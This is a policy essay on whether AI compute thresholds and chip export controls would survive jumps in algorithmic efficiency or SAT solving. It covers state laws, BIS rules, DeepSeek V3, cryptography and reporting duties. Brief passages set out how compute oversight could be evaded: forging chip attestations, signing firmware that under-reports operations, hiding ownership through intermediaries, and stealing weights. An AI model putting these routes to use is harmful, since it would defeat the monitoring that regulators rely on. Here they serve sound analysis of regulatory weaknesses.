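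The Illinois, California and New York laws define a frontier model in nearly the same words. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions "materially identical". The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York originally defined large developers by their spending on compute, with a cutoff of $100 million according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A March 2026 amendment replaced this with a revenue test.

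US export controls are based on chip performance rather than training operations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the newest control requires exporters to have a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s. Data centres networked to work as a unit count as one.

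Controls on shipping chips to China have loosened. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips with case-by-case review. The November rule also rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

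The fullest defence of compute thresholds is Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommend training compute as an initial filter because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. Because it is an imperfect proxy for risk, they argue that crossing a threshold should lead to closer scrutiny rather than determine what a developer must do about its model. Their argument and the case for chip controls rest on four premises.

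### Capability tracks training compute

Language models learn mainly through pretraining, in which they predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Loss measures their prediction error as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers have found that loss falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at other tasks, so the number of operations used in training gives some indication of what a model can do.

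The main objection is that much recent progress came from elsewhere. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability when reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, which allowed only five attempts at each task and no external tools.

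Ivanov tried to measure this effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose about 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. The estimate may understate the problem for compute thresholds, because better algorithms also lower the loss that a fixed amount of compute can reach.

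One reply is that the state laws count reinforcement learning, so some of the effort behind these gains moves a model towards the threshold. But the laws don't count the computing power a model uses when it answers questions. Another reply is that a filter needs only a rough correlation. That is persuasive if the filter is meant to find models that deserve a closer look, but a rough correlation doesn't guarantee that a model below the threshold is harmless.

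### Algorithmic efficiency improves gradually

If developers need less compute each year for the same result, a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models with a given capability. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A run of 10^25 operations with algorithms four times as efficient as those at the reference date has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 operations.

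*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of this gain, based on results from hundreds of published models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. From 2012 to 2023, this compounded to a gain of about 22,000-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that total by removing individual innovations from small models and measuring how much compute each had saved. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Multiplied together, these give a gain of less than 100-fold, far below the 22,000-fold total.

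Their explanation is that the biggest improvements save more compute at larger scale. The most important was the change from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale of the largest training runs of 2017. The other scale-dependent change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

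This makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose the transformer's advantage over an LSTM doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and training runs grow 4.1-fold a year, the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. Even if nobody invents anything, efficiency then rises by about 53% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the transformer. Two regulators who chose different reference algorithms would therefore calculate different values of effective compute for the same model.

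The evidence for scale dependence is not conclusive. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and extrapolated over many orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues looked for scale dependence in their historical data and judged it negligible. But compute and publication date rise together in such data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a better algorithm from that of a bigger training run, so the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues seem more convincing on this point. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect matters less inside AI companies, because they probably compare new algorithms with recent ones every few months.

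Better data also make training more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. This too is a small-scale result. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less, and that the main value of many model improvements was to make larger training runs possible.

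All these figures are averages over years, so they reveal little about sudden changes. The strongest recent evidence against gradual progress comes from the evaluation group METR. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

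Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not necessarily mean sevenfold faster algorithmic progress. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve, and a break of this size probably reflects better models. But without OpenAI's compute figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from algorithms.

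Even if gw is right, the case is awkward for regulators because improvements that researchers make gradually can reach users all at once in a single company release.

### A 100-fold gain in one step

Suppose a new training method makes pretraining 100 times as efficient overnight. A run of 10^24 operations would then match an earlier run of 10^26. If efficiency otherwise tripled each year, the same gain would take about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). That is less than the ten years of progress AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. But it would be a large change for a law with a fixed threshold, as the following estimates for H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed show.

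| | 10^26 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for a 90-day run | 32,500 | 325 |
| Rental cost at $2 per chip-hour | $140 million | $1.4 million |
| Time on 12,000,000 TPP | 10.6 years | 39 days |

The state thresholds would have to fall to 10^24, and the EU's to 10^23, to cover the same capability as before. A gradual gain would eventually require the same reductions, but officials would have four years to anticipate them.

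The example assumes that small developers get the full gain. If the method's advantage grew with the square root of scale, a run that took 10^26 operations with the old method would take 10^24, a hundredfold saving, but one that took 10^24 would take 10^23, only a tenfold saving. Developers with modest budgets would therefore gain less than the largest ones. The example also leaves open whether faster combinatorial search could produce a gain of either size.

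### Frontier training needs scarce, visible hardware

Few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments can restrict the supply. Tens of thousands of these chips in one place need a large building and a lot of electricity, which governments can monitor. A developer's declared training compute is also easier to verify, because the number of chips and their running time limit how many operations the developer could have performed.

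A developer can use chips without owning them, and the November 2026 remote-access rule responds to this problem. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a similar, older requirement, under which a licence depends on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered. The remote-access rule still relies on what the exporter knows about a data centre's customers, and a customer that wants to hide its ownership has an incentive to use intermediaries.

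Efficiency is a deeper problem because it reduces the number of chips a developer needs. In the example above, 325 H100s could do in 90 days what used to take 32,500. A cluster of 325 is well below the limit for remote access and much harder to notice.

Scale-dependent progress offers a partial reply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates it with an extreme model, in which capability C depends on algorithm quality A and training compute T:

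C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because this developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithm. The same change raises the capability of a developer with T = 1,000 from 10,000 to 1,000,000. If capability worked this way, a leap in algorithms would make scarce hardware more valuable, and chip controls would still restrict what a rival could build.

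But the same paper suggests that past algorithms have favoured large scale partly because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited it. A company cut off from advanced chips has a strong reason to look for methods that work well on a few hundred. The historical pattern may therefore not apply to the developers the controls are meant to hold back.

### Diffusion is slow enough for rules to be revised

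A threshold can be wrong for a while without much harm if only a few well-known companies can use the new method. Regulators can talk to those companies, study the method and change the threshold before everyone else can use it.

How long smaller developers take to catch up depends largely on secrecy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders. Its basic version assumes that everyone benefits from improvements in algorithms and hardware. If leading companies keep some improvements secret, smaller ones catch up more slowly, but they still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared.

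However, secrets about algorithms may not last. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms on the same day that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and outsiders took only two months to reproduce quantum circuits that Google had withheld. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that if developers agree to limit pretraining but continue their research, they will accumulate better algorithms that they aren't using. Someone could leak or steal these algorithms, or a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. The paper still supports such a limit, because a delay is useful even if some of the progress is recovered later.

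The speed of lawmaking varies just as much. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it that December and signed the amendment in March 2026. The Act takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months after it passed. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls more than fivefold in that time. BIS, by contrast, filed its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into effect three days later, before taking public comments. The EU can amend its threshold at a speed somewhere between these two. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but the legislature has to act on them.

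Even a revised threshold can include models that pose little new risk and miss some that matter more. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of the 200 will be far behind the leaders, while a more efficient model below the threshold might deserve more attention. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the low-risk models but also more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would have the opposite effect.

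### DeepSeek, January 2025

The premises have already had one public test. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that did about as well as leading American models on many benchmarks. DeepSeek reported that the final training run cost $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors worried that AI might need far fewer chips than they had expected.

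Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. Those billions were a weak baseline because they covered data centres, salaries and many training runs. DeepSeek calculated its figure by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and said in its report that the total left out earlier research and experiments.

Operation counts give a fairer comparison. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25, or 11.5 times as many, yet V3 scored higher on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. At a threefold gain per year, an 11.5-fold gain takes about 2.2 years. V3 was released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, so it was at most 1.8 years ahead of the trend.

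Even that is probably too generous, because Llama was not the most efficient model of its time. It used all its parameters for every token, whereas V3 was a mixture of experts, a known design that uses only a fraction of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost roughly fit the existing trend and that the model came close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei ran a competitor and favoured export controls, but the arithmetic also supports his claim. By June 2025 Nvidia's shares had reached a new record, which suggests that investors no longer expected efficiency to reduce demand for chips.

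DeepSeek made real engineering improvements, but the apparent sudden jump looked much smaller once people used a better baseline. Gradual progress was still a problem for regulators. V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk, yet it competed with models that were probably above the threshold.

The hardware evidence is mixed. The first US controls did not keep suitable chips out of China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with those controls, and the US restricted the H800 in October 2023. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests that the controls did constrain it. The 2026 limit on remote access would not stop a repeat of V3's final run. The run took 2.8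 million chip-hours, which a data centre just under 12,000,000 TPP could supply in about five months.

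## Whether a jump in combinatorial search would reach AI, and which rules would survive it

Most progress in AI, including the engineering choices that made DeepSeek's training cheaper, has had little to do with combinatorial search, because developers don't train neural networks by solving SAT or similar problems. They use gradient descent, which improves a network's weights in many small steps.

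Gradient descent can be shown with a network that has a single weight w and predicts w × x for an input x. Suppose w is 1, the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. The network predicts 2, so the squared error is 16. The derivative of the error with respect to w is −16, so raising w lowers the error. A step size of 0.1 raises w by 1.6, to 2.6. The prediction becomes 5.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64. Training a language model adjusts billions of weights in this way, and most of the computation is matrix multiplication.

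Gradient descent only has to find weights that work well, not an exact solution, so a faster SAT solver would not speed it up directly. Faster search could still affect AI if it reduced the computation needed for the arithmetic, replaced gradient descent, improved chips and software, or broke the cryptography that protects them.

### Faster arithmetic

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that searches for better programs. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and the system uses the scores to choose which versions to change next. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which made an important routine, or kernel, in the Gemini models 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

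These two figures imply that the kernel took about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress.

AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which is a hard combinatorial problem. Its rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power on average. A perfect scheduler might recover more, but only from capacity that would otherwise be idle.

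Gains can be larger elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. At the same rate of threefold a year, a doubling equals seven or eight months of progress. But Google DeepMind does not say how well Klarna had tuned the model beforehand, so the baseline may have been weak.

It is also unclear how much a better SAT algorithm would help with this kind of search. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve's approach to kernels for graphics processors. At every step, the system compiles a candidate, checks its output and measures its speed. A SAT solver might help with checking the output, but the system would still have to run the kernel to measure its speed.

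New theorems about arithmetic are further from practical use. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. Extra additions or data movement could easily cancel that 2% saving. The 2026 algorithm with exponent 9/4 has the same problem on a larger scale.

The refutation of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) has one link to language models. In a transformer, the attention mechanism compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that this quadratic growth is unavoidable unless SETH is false. Now that SETH has been refuted, the proof no longer rules out a faster method, but as with edit distance, the new SAT algorithms don't provide one.

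### Learning as a search for a small program

Learning can also be posed as a search for weights or a program that reproduces all the training examples. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) studied a network in which two nodes read the inputs and a third combines their results. Each node outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete.

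Developers have trained much larger networks despite this result. They don't need a perfect fit, their data are not worst cases, and they use smoother nodes, a case Blum and Rivest left open. Lance Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could coexist with neural networks that work well on the problems people care about.

But the result also implies that a fast SAT algorithm would find perfect weights whenever they exist. It could find circuits too, which might be more useful. Given a list of examples, one could ask for a circuit with at most 1,000 gates that reproduces all of them, then lower the limit until no such circuit exists.

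A small circuit that fits many examples probably works on new ones too. Suppose a circuit can be described in a million bits and fits 100 million random examples. At most 2^1,000,000 circuits have descriptions of that length. The probability that a given circuit fits all the examples despite erring on more than 1% of inputs is below 0.99^100,000,000, or about e^(−1,000,000). The chance that any circuit with that error rate fits them all is therefore at most about (2/e)^1,000,000, which is practically zero.

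*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) named a world in which P = NP, or something nearly as good, holds "Algorithmica". Andrews's lecture notes, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2011), sum up its consequences as "AI rules" and "Cryptography is dead". In Heuristica, another of the five worlds, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, according to Computational Complexity's *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004). Being able to solve average cases easily might be enough for learning, which rarely involves worst cases.

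The size of the formulas is a serious obstacle even in Algorithmica. A million bits can describe a circuit of roughly 30,000 gates. A straightforward SAT formula needs a variable for each gate's value on each example, or 3 trillion variables for 100 million examples. An algorithm that took n² steps on a formula with n variables would need about 10^25 steps, roughly the number of training operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would require at least 10^24 variables, and the same algorithm would then need at least 10^48 steps.

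Researchers could shrink the formula by starting with a few examples and adding only those that the current circuit gets wrong. They might also find that small circuits can do much of what large networks do, but nobody knows whether this is true of language. "AI rules" therefore describes what polynomial time permits in principle and is a poor forecast of the first few years.

### Chips, programs and verification

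Chip designers already use SAT solvers to check whether two circuits compute the same function. They connect both circuits to the same inputs and encode as a formula the question of whether any input makes the outputs differ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the circuits are equivalent. Testing all 2^64 inputs of a multiplier for 32-bit numbers, at a billion per second, would take almost 600 years.

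A jump in combinatorial search could reach AI through chip design. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a highly optimised multiplication circuit, and Google DeepMind put the change into an upcoming AI chip after verifying that the circuit still worked. By 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in chip design. Google DeepMind also reports that the semiconductor company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times as fast.

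Any gain would arrive slowly because new chips take years to design, manufacture and install. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles about every two years. At that rate, if faster verification meant every future chip arrived six months earlier, buyers at any given date would get about 19% more performance per dollar.

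Program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a specification, is harder than checking a circuit. The program must be correct on every input, so a formula cannot simply list all the cases. A common method alternates between two searches. In the first, a solver proposes a program that works on a few sample inputs. The second looks for an input on which the program fails and adds it to the samples. The method ends when the second search proves that no such input exists. Faster search would speed up both steps and allow larger programs. It would help safety as well as capability, since engineers could prove more of the software around an AI system correct.

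Language models already write programs from informal descriptions, which are what most users have. A solver needs a precise specification, and for many tasks writing one is the hard part.

### Broken cryptography

AI companies and regulators rely on cryptography in several ways. An AI chip can use a secret key to sign statements about its identity and software. Remote monitoring of chips could depend on this technique, called attestation. Chips can also check the manufacturer's signature before installing new firmware, their built-in software. Companies encrypt model weights when they store or transmit them.

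An attacker who could work out a manufacturer's secret signing key from the public key used to check its signatures could sign firmware that under-reports how many operations a chip performs, and the chips would accept it. Someone who recovered a chip's own key could forge attestations for a chip that was really in another country. Basu and Sabin likewise warn that attackers could forge the signatures that authenticate software.

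Theft of model weights would undermine compute-based rules even more directly, because a thief who copies a model gets the result of 10^26 training operations without performing any of them. Encryption is only one barrier to theft, though, because weights usually have to be decrypted while the model runs.

If only some algorithms fail, engineers can replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement that the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics from the systems in which they found weaknesses. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency wants operators of national security systems to be able to swap algorithms easily. Swapping is difficult if a chip's circuits support only one algorithm. Basu and Sabin add that many organisations do not know which algorithms they use and that some upgrades require new equipment.

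An efficient algorithm for SAT would leave almost no secure cryptography to switch to. Andrews's notes give the reason. Suppose f is any function that is quick to compute, such as one that turns a secret key into a public key. Finding an x with f(x) = y is an NP search problem, because anyone can check a proposed x by computing f(x). If SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, then P = NP and x can be found in polynomial time. The same argument applies to the post-quantum standards. One of the few exceptions is the one-time pad, which needs a random secret key as long as the message.

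### Three cases

The effect would depend on the kind of advance. The table compares three: a theorem with no practical use at any input size, a solver 100 times as fast as current ones on industrial formulas, and an algorithm that solves every SAT formula in about n² steps.

| Advance | Premises that fail | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with no usable size | None | – |
| 100-fold faster industrial solver | None outright, but efficiency may jump by a few months' progress | Months for software, years for chips |
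| Quadratic algorithm for SAT | Slow diffusion | Days, if someone publishes it |
| | Scarce, visible hardware (in part) | Days to months |
| | Gradual efficiency gains, and capability that tracks training compute | Probably years, if at all |

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an example of the theorem. Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog in November 2026 that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat clause learning in practice. The refutation therefore gives regulators no reason to change a threshold. They should care more that AI models found it, because the same models can look for better training methods.

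A 100-fold faster solver would be very useful to chip designers, but its effect on AI training would be much smaller. Even if it led to kernels that made whole training runs 20% faster, far more than AlphaEvolve's 1%, that would equal only about two months of ordinary progress. The solver would not endanger encryption. If the speedup carried over to searching for a 128-bit key, the work would fall from 2^128 to about 2^121 steps, which is still too many to be practical.

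The quadratic algorithm would affect different problems at very different times. The next table assumes one processor running a billion steps per second and hidden constants of 1. The numbers of variables are illustrative.

| Task | Variables | Time at n² | Time at n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a 128-bit key | 10,000 | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Compare two large circuits | 10 million | 28 hours | 32,000 years |
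| Fit a 30,000-gate circuit to 100 million examples | 3 trillion | 290 million years | 9 × 10^20 years |

Encryption would fail first because its formulas are small. Attackers could start attacking it within days of getting a working program, and regulators could no longer trust signed reports from chips. But advanced chips would still be hard to make, and inspectors could still count them and measure a building's electricity use. The hardware premise would therefore partly hold until thieves obtained the weights of leading models.

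Learning by search would be the last use to become practical. Many processors might make 10^25 steps feasible, but only if the algorithm could be split efficiently among them, and SAT solvers have not split well in the past. A cubic algorithm would still break encryption but would be nearly useless for fitting circuits to large data sets. To judge the effect on AI, regulators would therefore need to know the algorithm's exponent and constants, not just that it runs in polynomial time.

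### Whether to welcome an efficient algorithm

Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but would prefer to be wrong. In his December post on Computational Complexity, he calls the worry about cryptography "short-term thinking". He says an efficient algorithm would help people optimise everything and solve hard problems such as curing diseases. He thinks AI is already providing some of these benefits, in a world he calls Optiland, but that P = NP would bring them faster and without the fear that language models might turn against people.

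The argument is serious because the security losses would be mostly temporary if society could rebuild, while better medicines and transport would last. A SAT solver also has no goals of its own. But someone could use it to build more capable AI, so the fear of AI might remain.

The argument's main weakness is that Optiland leaves P = NP with less to offer. A month earlier, Fortnow himself had asked what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that other methods could not already do. In routing, for example, Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve improved the efficiency of FM Logistic's routes by 10.4% over an already heavily optimised solution, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. A perfect algorithm might shorten the routes further, but only to a limit, because the trucks would still have to visit every stop.

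The benefits would also take longer to arrive than the harm. To find a drug by solving a formula, researchers would need a formula that described the disease accurately, and they would still have to run clinical trials. An attacker could start with public keys and intercepted messages that already exist. Banks could not just install better encryption, because any practical replacement would probably be easy to break too. A weak form of protection might survive a quadratic algorithm if a user who did a billion steps of computing could force an attacker to do 10^18. But every secure connection would then take about a second of computing, and nobody has shown that such a scheme would be reliable.

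The security case seems stronger for the first few years. Fortnow may still be right about the long run, especially if the algorithm reveals structure in problems that language models handle badly.

### Who gains from an efficiency jump

An efficiency jump helps both small and large developers, but in different ways. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Improvements in chips raise f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a. Either kind of improvement has two effects:

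- **The access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys higher performance.

An example of the access effect is the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Suppose three developers can use 10^26, 10^24 and 10^22 operations for training, and a new method makes all training 100 times as efficient. They can now train models that would have taken 10^28, 10^26 and 10^24 operations with the old method. Each of the two smaller developers can match what the next larger one could do before. But the leader has improved by the same factor and still has 100 times as much effective compute as the next developer. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large investors to keep discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous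 ones.

When a task has a performance ceiling, the leaders' advantage shrinks, and a jump mainly helps small actors. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget gains almost nothing. Codebreaking has a ceiling too, because a recovered key is no more useful to a company with a million chips than to a criminal with one.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their more advanced models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. This depends on how long a leader has a capability before it spreads to others. With a threefold gain each year, the developer with 10^24 operations would need about 4.2 years to catch up with a model that took 10^26. After a sudden 100-fold gain that everyone shares, it would need only enough time to adopt the method and train a model. In some fields,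 such as biotechnology, a better model may not make defence possible even if there is time.

The basic model assumes that everyone gets the new method at once. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies increasingly keep their algorithms secret, which widens their lead. There is also evidence that some algorithms save more compute at larger scale, which would widen it further. But a company that publishes its weights gives everyone the capability immediately and cannot take it back.

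### Policy replies

Legislators could make thresholds adjustable. Each year, an agency might estimate how much more efficient training had become and divide the threshold by that factor. The rules would then still cover the same capability, but after a 100-fold gain they would also cover training runs that cost only about $1.4 million. The access effect would increase the number of developers with that capability, and the agency might not have enough staff to supervise them all.

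A threshold could instead be relative, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. It would rise automatically as the largest runs grew, and it would cover few models. But it would miss small developers who had just reached a dangerous capability. Both kinds of threshold assume that training compute still predicts capability, so neither would work well if someone learned to build powerful systems by searching for small programs.

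Capability tests do not depend on how a developer built a model. If a system can help an amateur make a weapon, the test result matters equally whether training took 10^26 operations or 10^20. Pilz and colleagues recommend such tests for large developers but warn that developers may miss some dangerous capabilities before release. Compute thresholds now determine which models to test. Without them, regulators might not learn about a small developer's model until it appeared on the market or caused harm.

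Rules could also apply to developers instead of individual models. California, New York and Illinois already do this in part, since their heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue. A better algorithm does not reduce a large company's revenue, so a rule based on revenue alone would still cover the likely pioneers after a 100-fold jump. The current state laws would not, because they also require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Removing that condition would fix the problem for large companies, but the rules would still not cover a start-up with no revenue or a group using stolen weights.

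Lastly, governments could require developers to report major algorithmic discoveries. Voluntary reporting had an early test when OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses they had found while testing unreleased models. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who linked this cooperation to commitments AI companies had made in a White House accord.

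The reporting seems to have worked better than the public warnings. On the day the NSA urged faster encryption upgrades, a separate official statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose. A reporting law should therefore also specify who informs the public and what the first statement must include, such as the affected standards and how urgent the upgrades are.

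Companies would have less reason to voluntarily report a discovery about training than a weakness in cryptography. The weaknesses in cryptography threatened their own systems and customers, whereas a cheaper training method is a valuable trade secret that harms nobody immediately. A legal duty to report would therefore make more difference for discoveries about training.

The reporting duty would need a clear trigger. It could apply to any set of methods that, within 12 months, cuts the compute needed for a fixed result at least tenfold compared with the developer's own best earlier method. If the normal gain is threefold a year, a tenfold gain is about two years of progress in one, so ordinary improvements would not qualify. Using the developer's own method as the baseline would prevent claims exaggerated by comparison with an outdated competitor. The regulator would have to choose the tests,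 because a company could otherwise avoid reporting by picking one on which its gain was only ninefold.

The choice of agency matters too, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, which gives it a reason to keep a weakness secret. Any agency that collected such reports would become a target for spies. A reporting duty in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, and OpenAI and Anthropic note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Early warning is useful only while the discoverer is ahead, and the simultaneous refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggest that the lead may be short.
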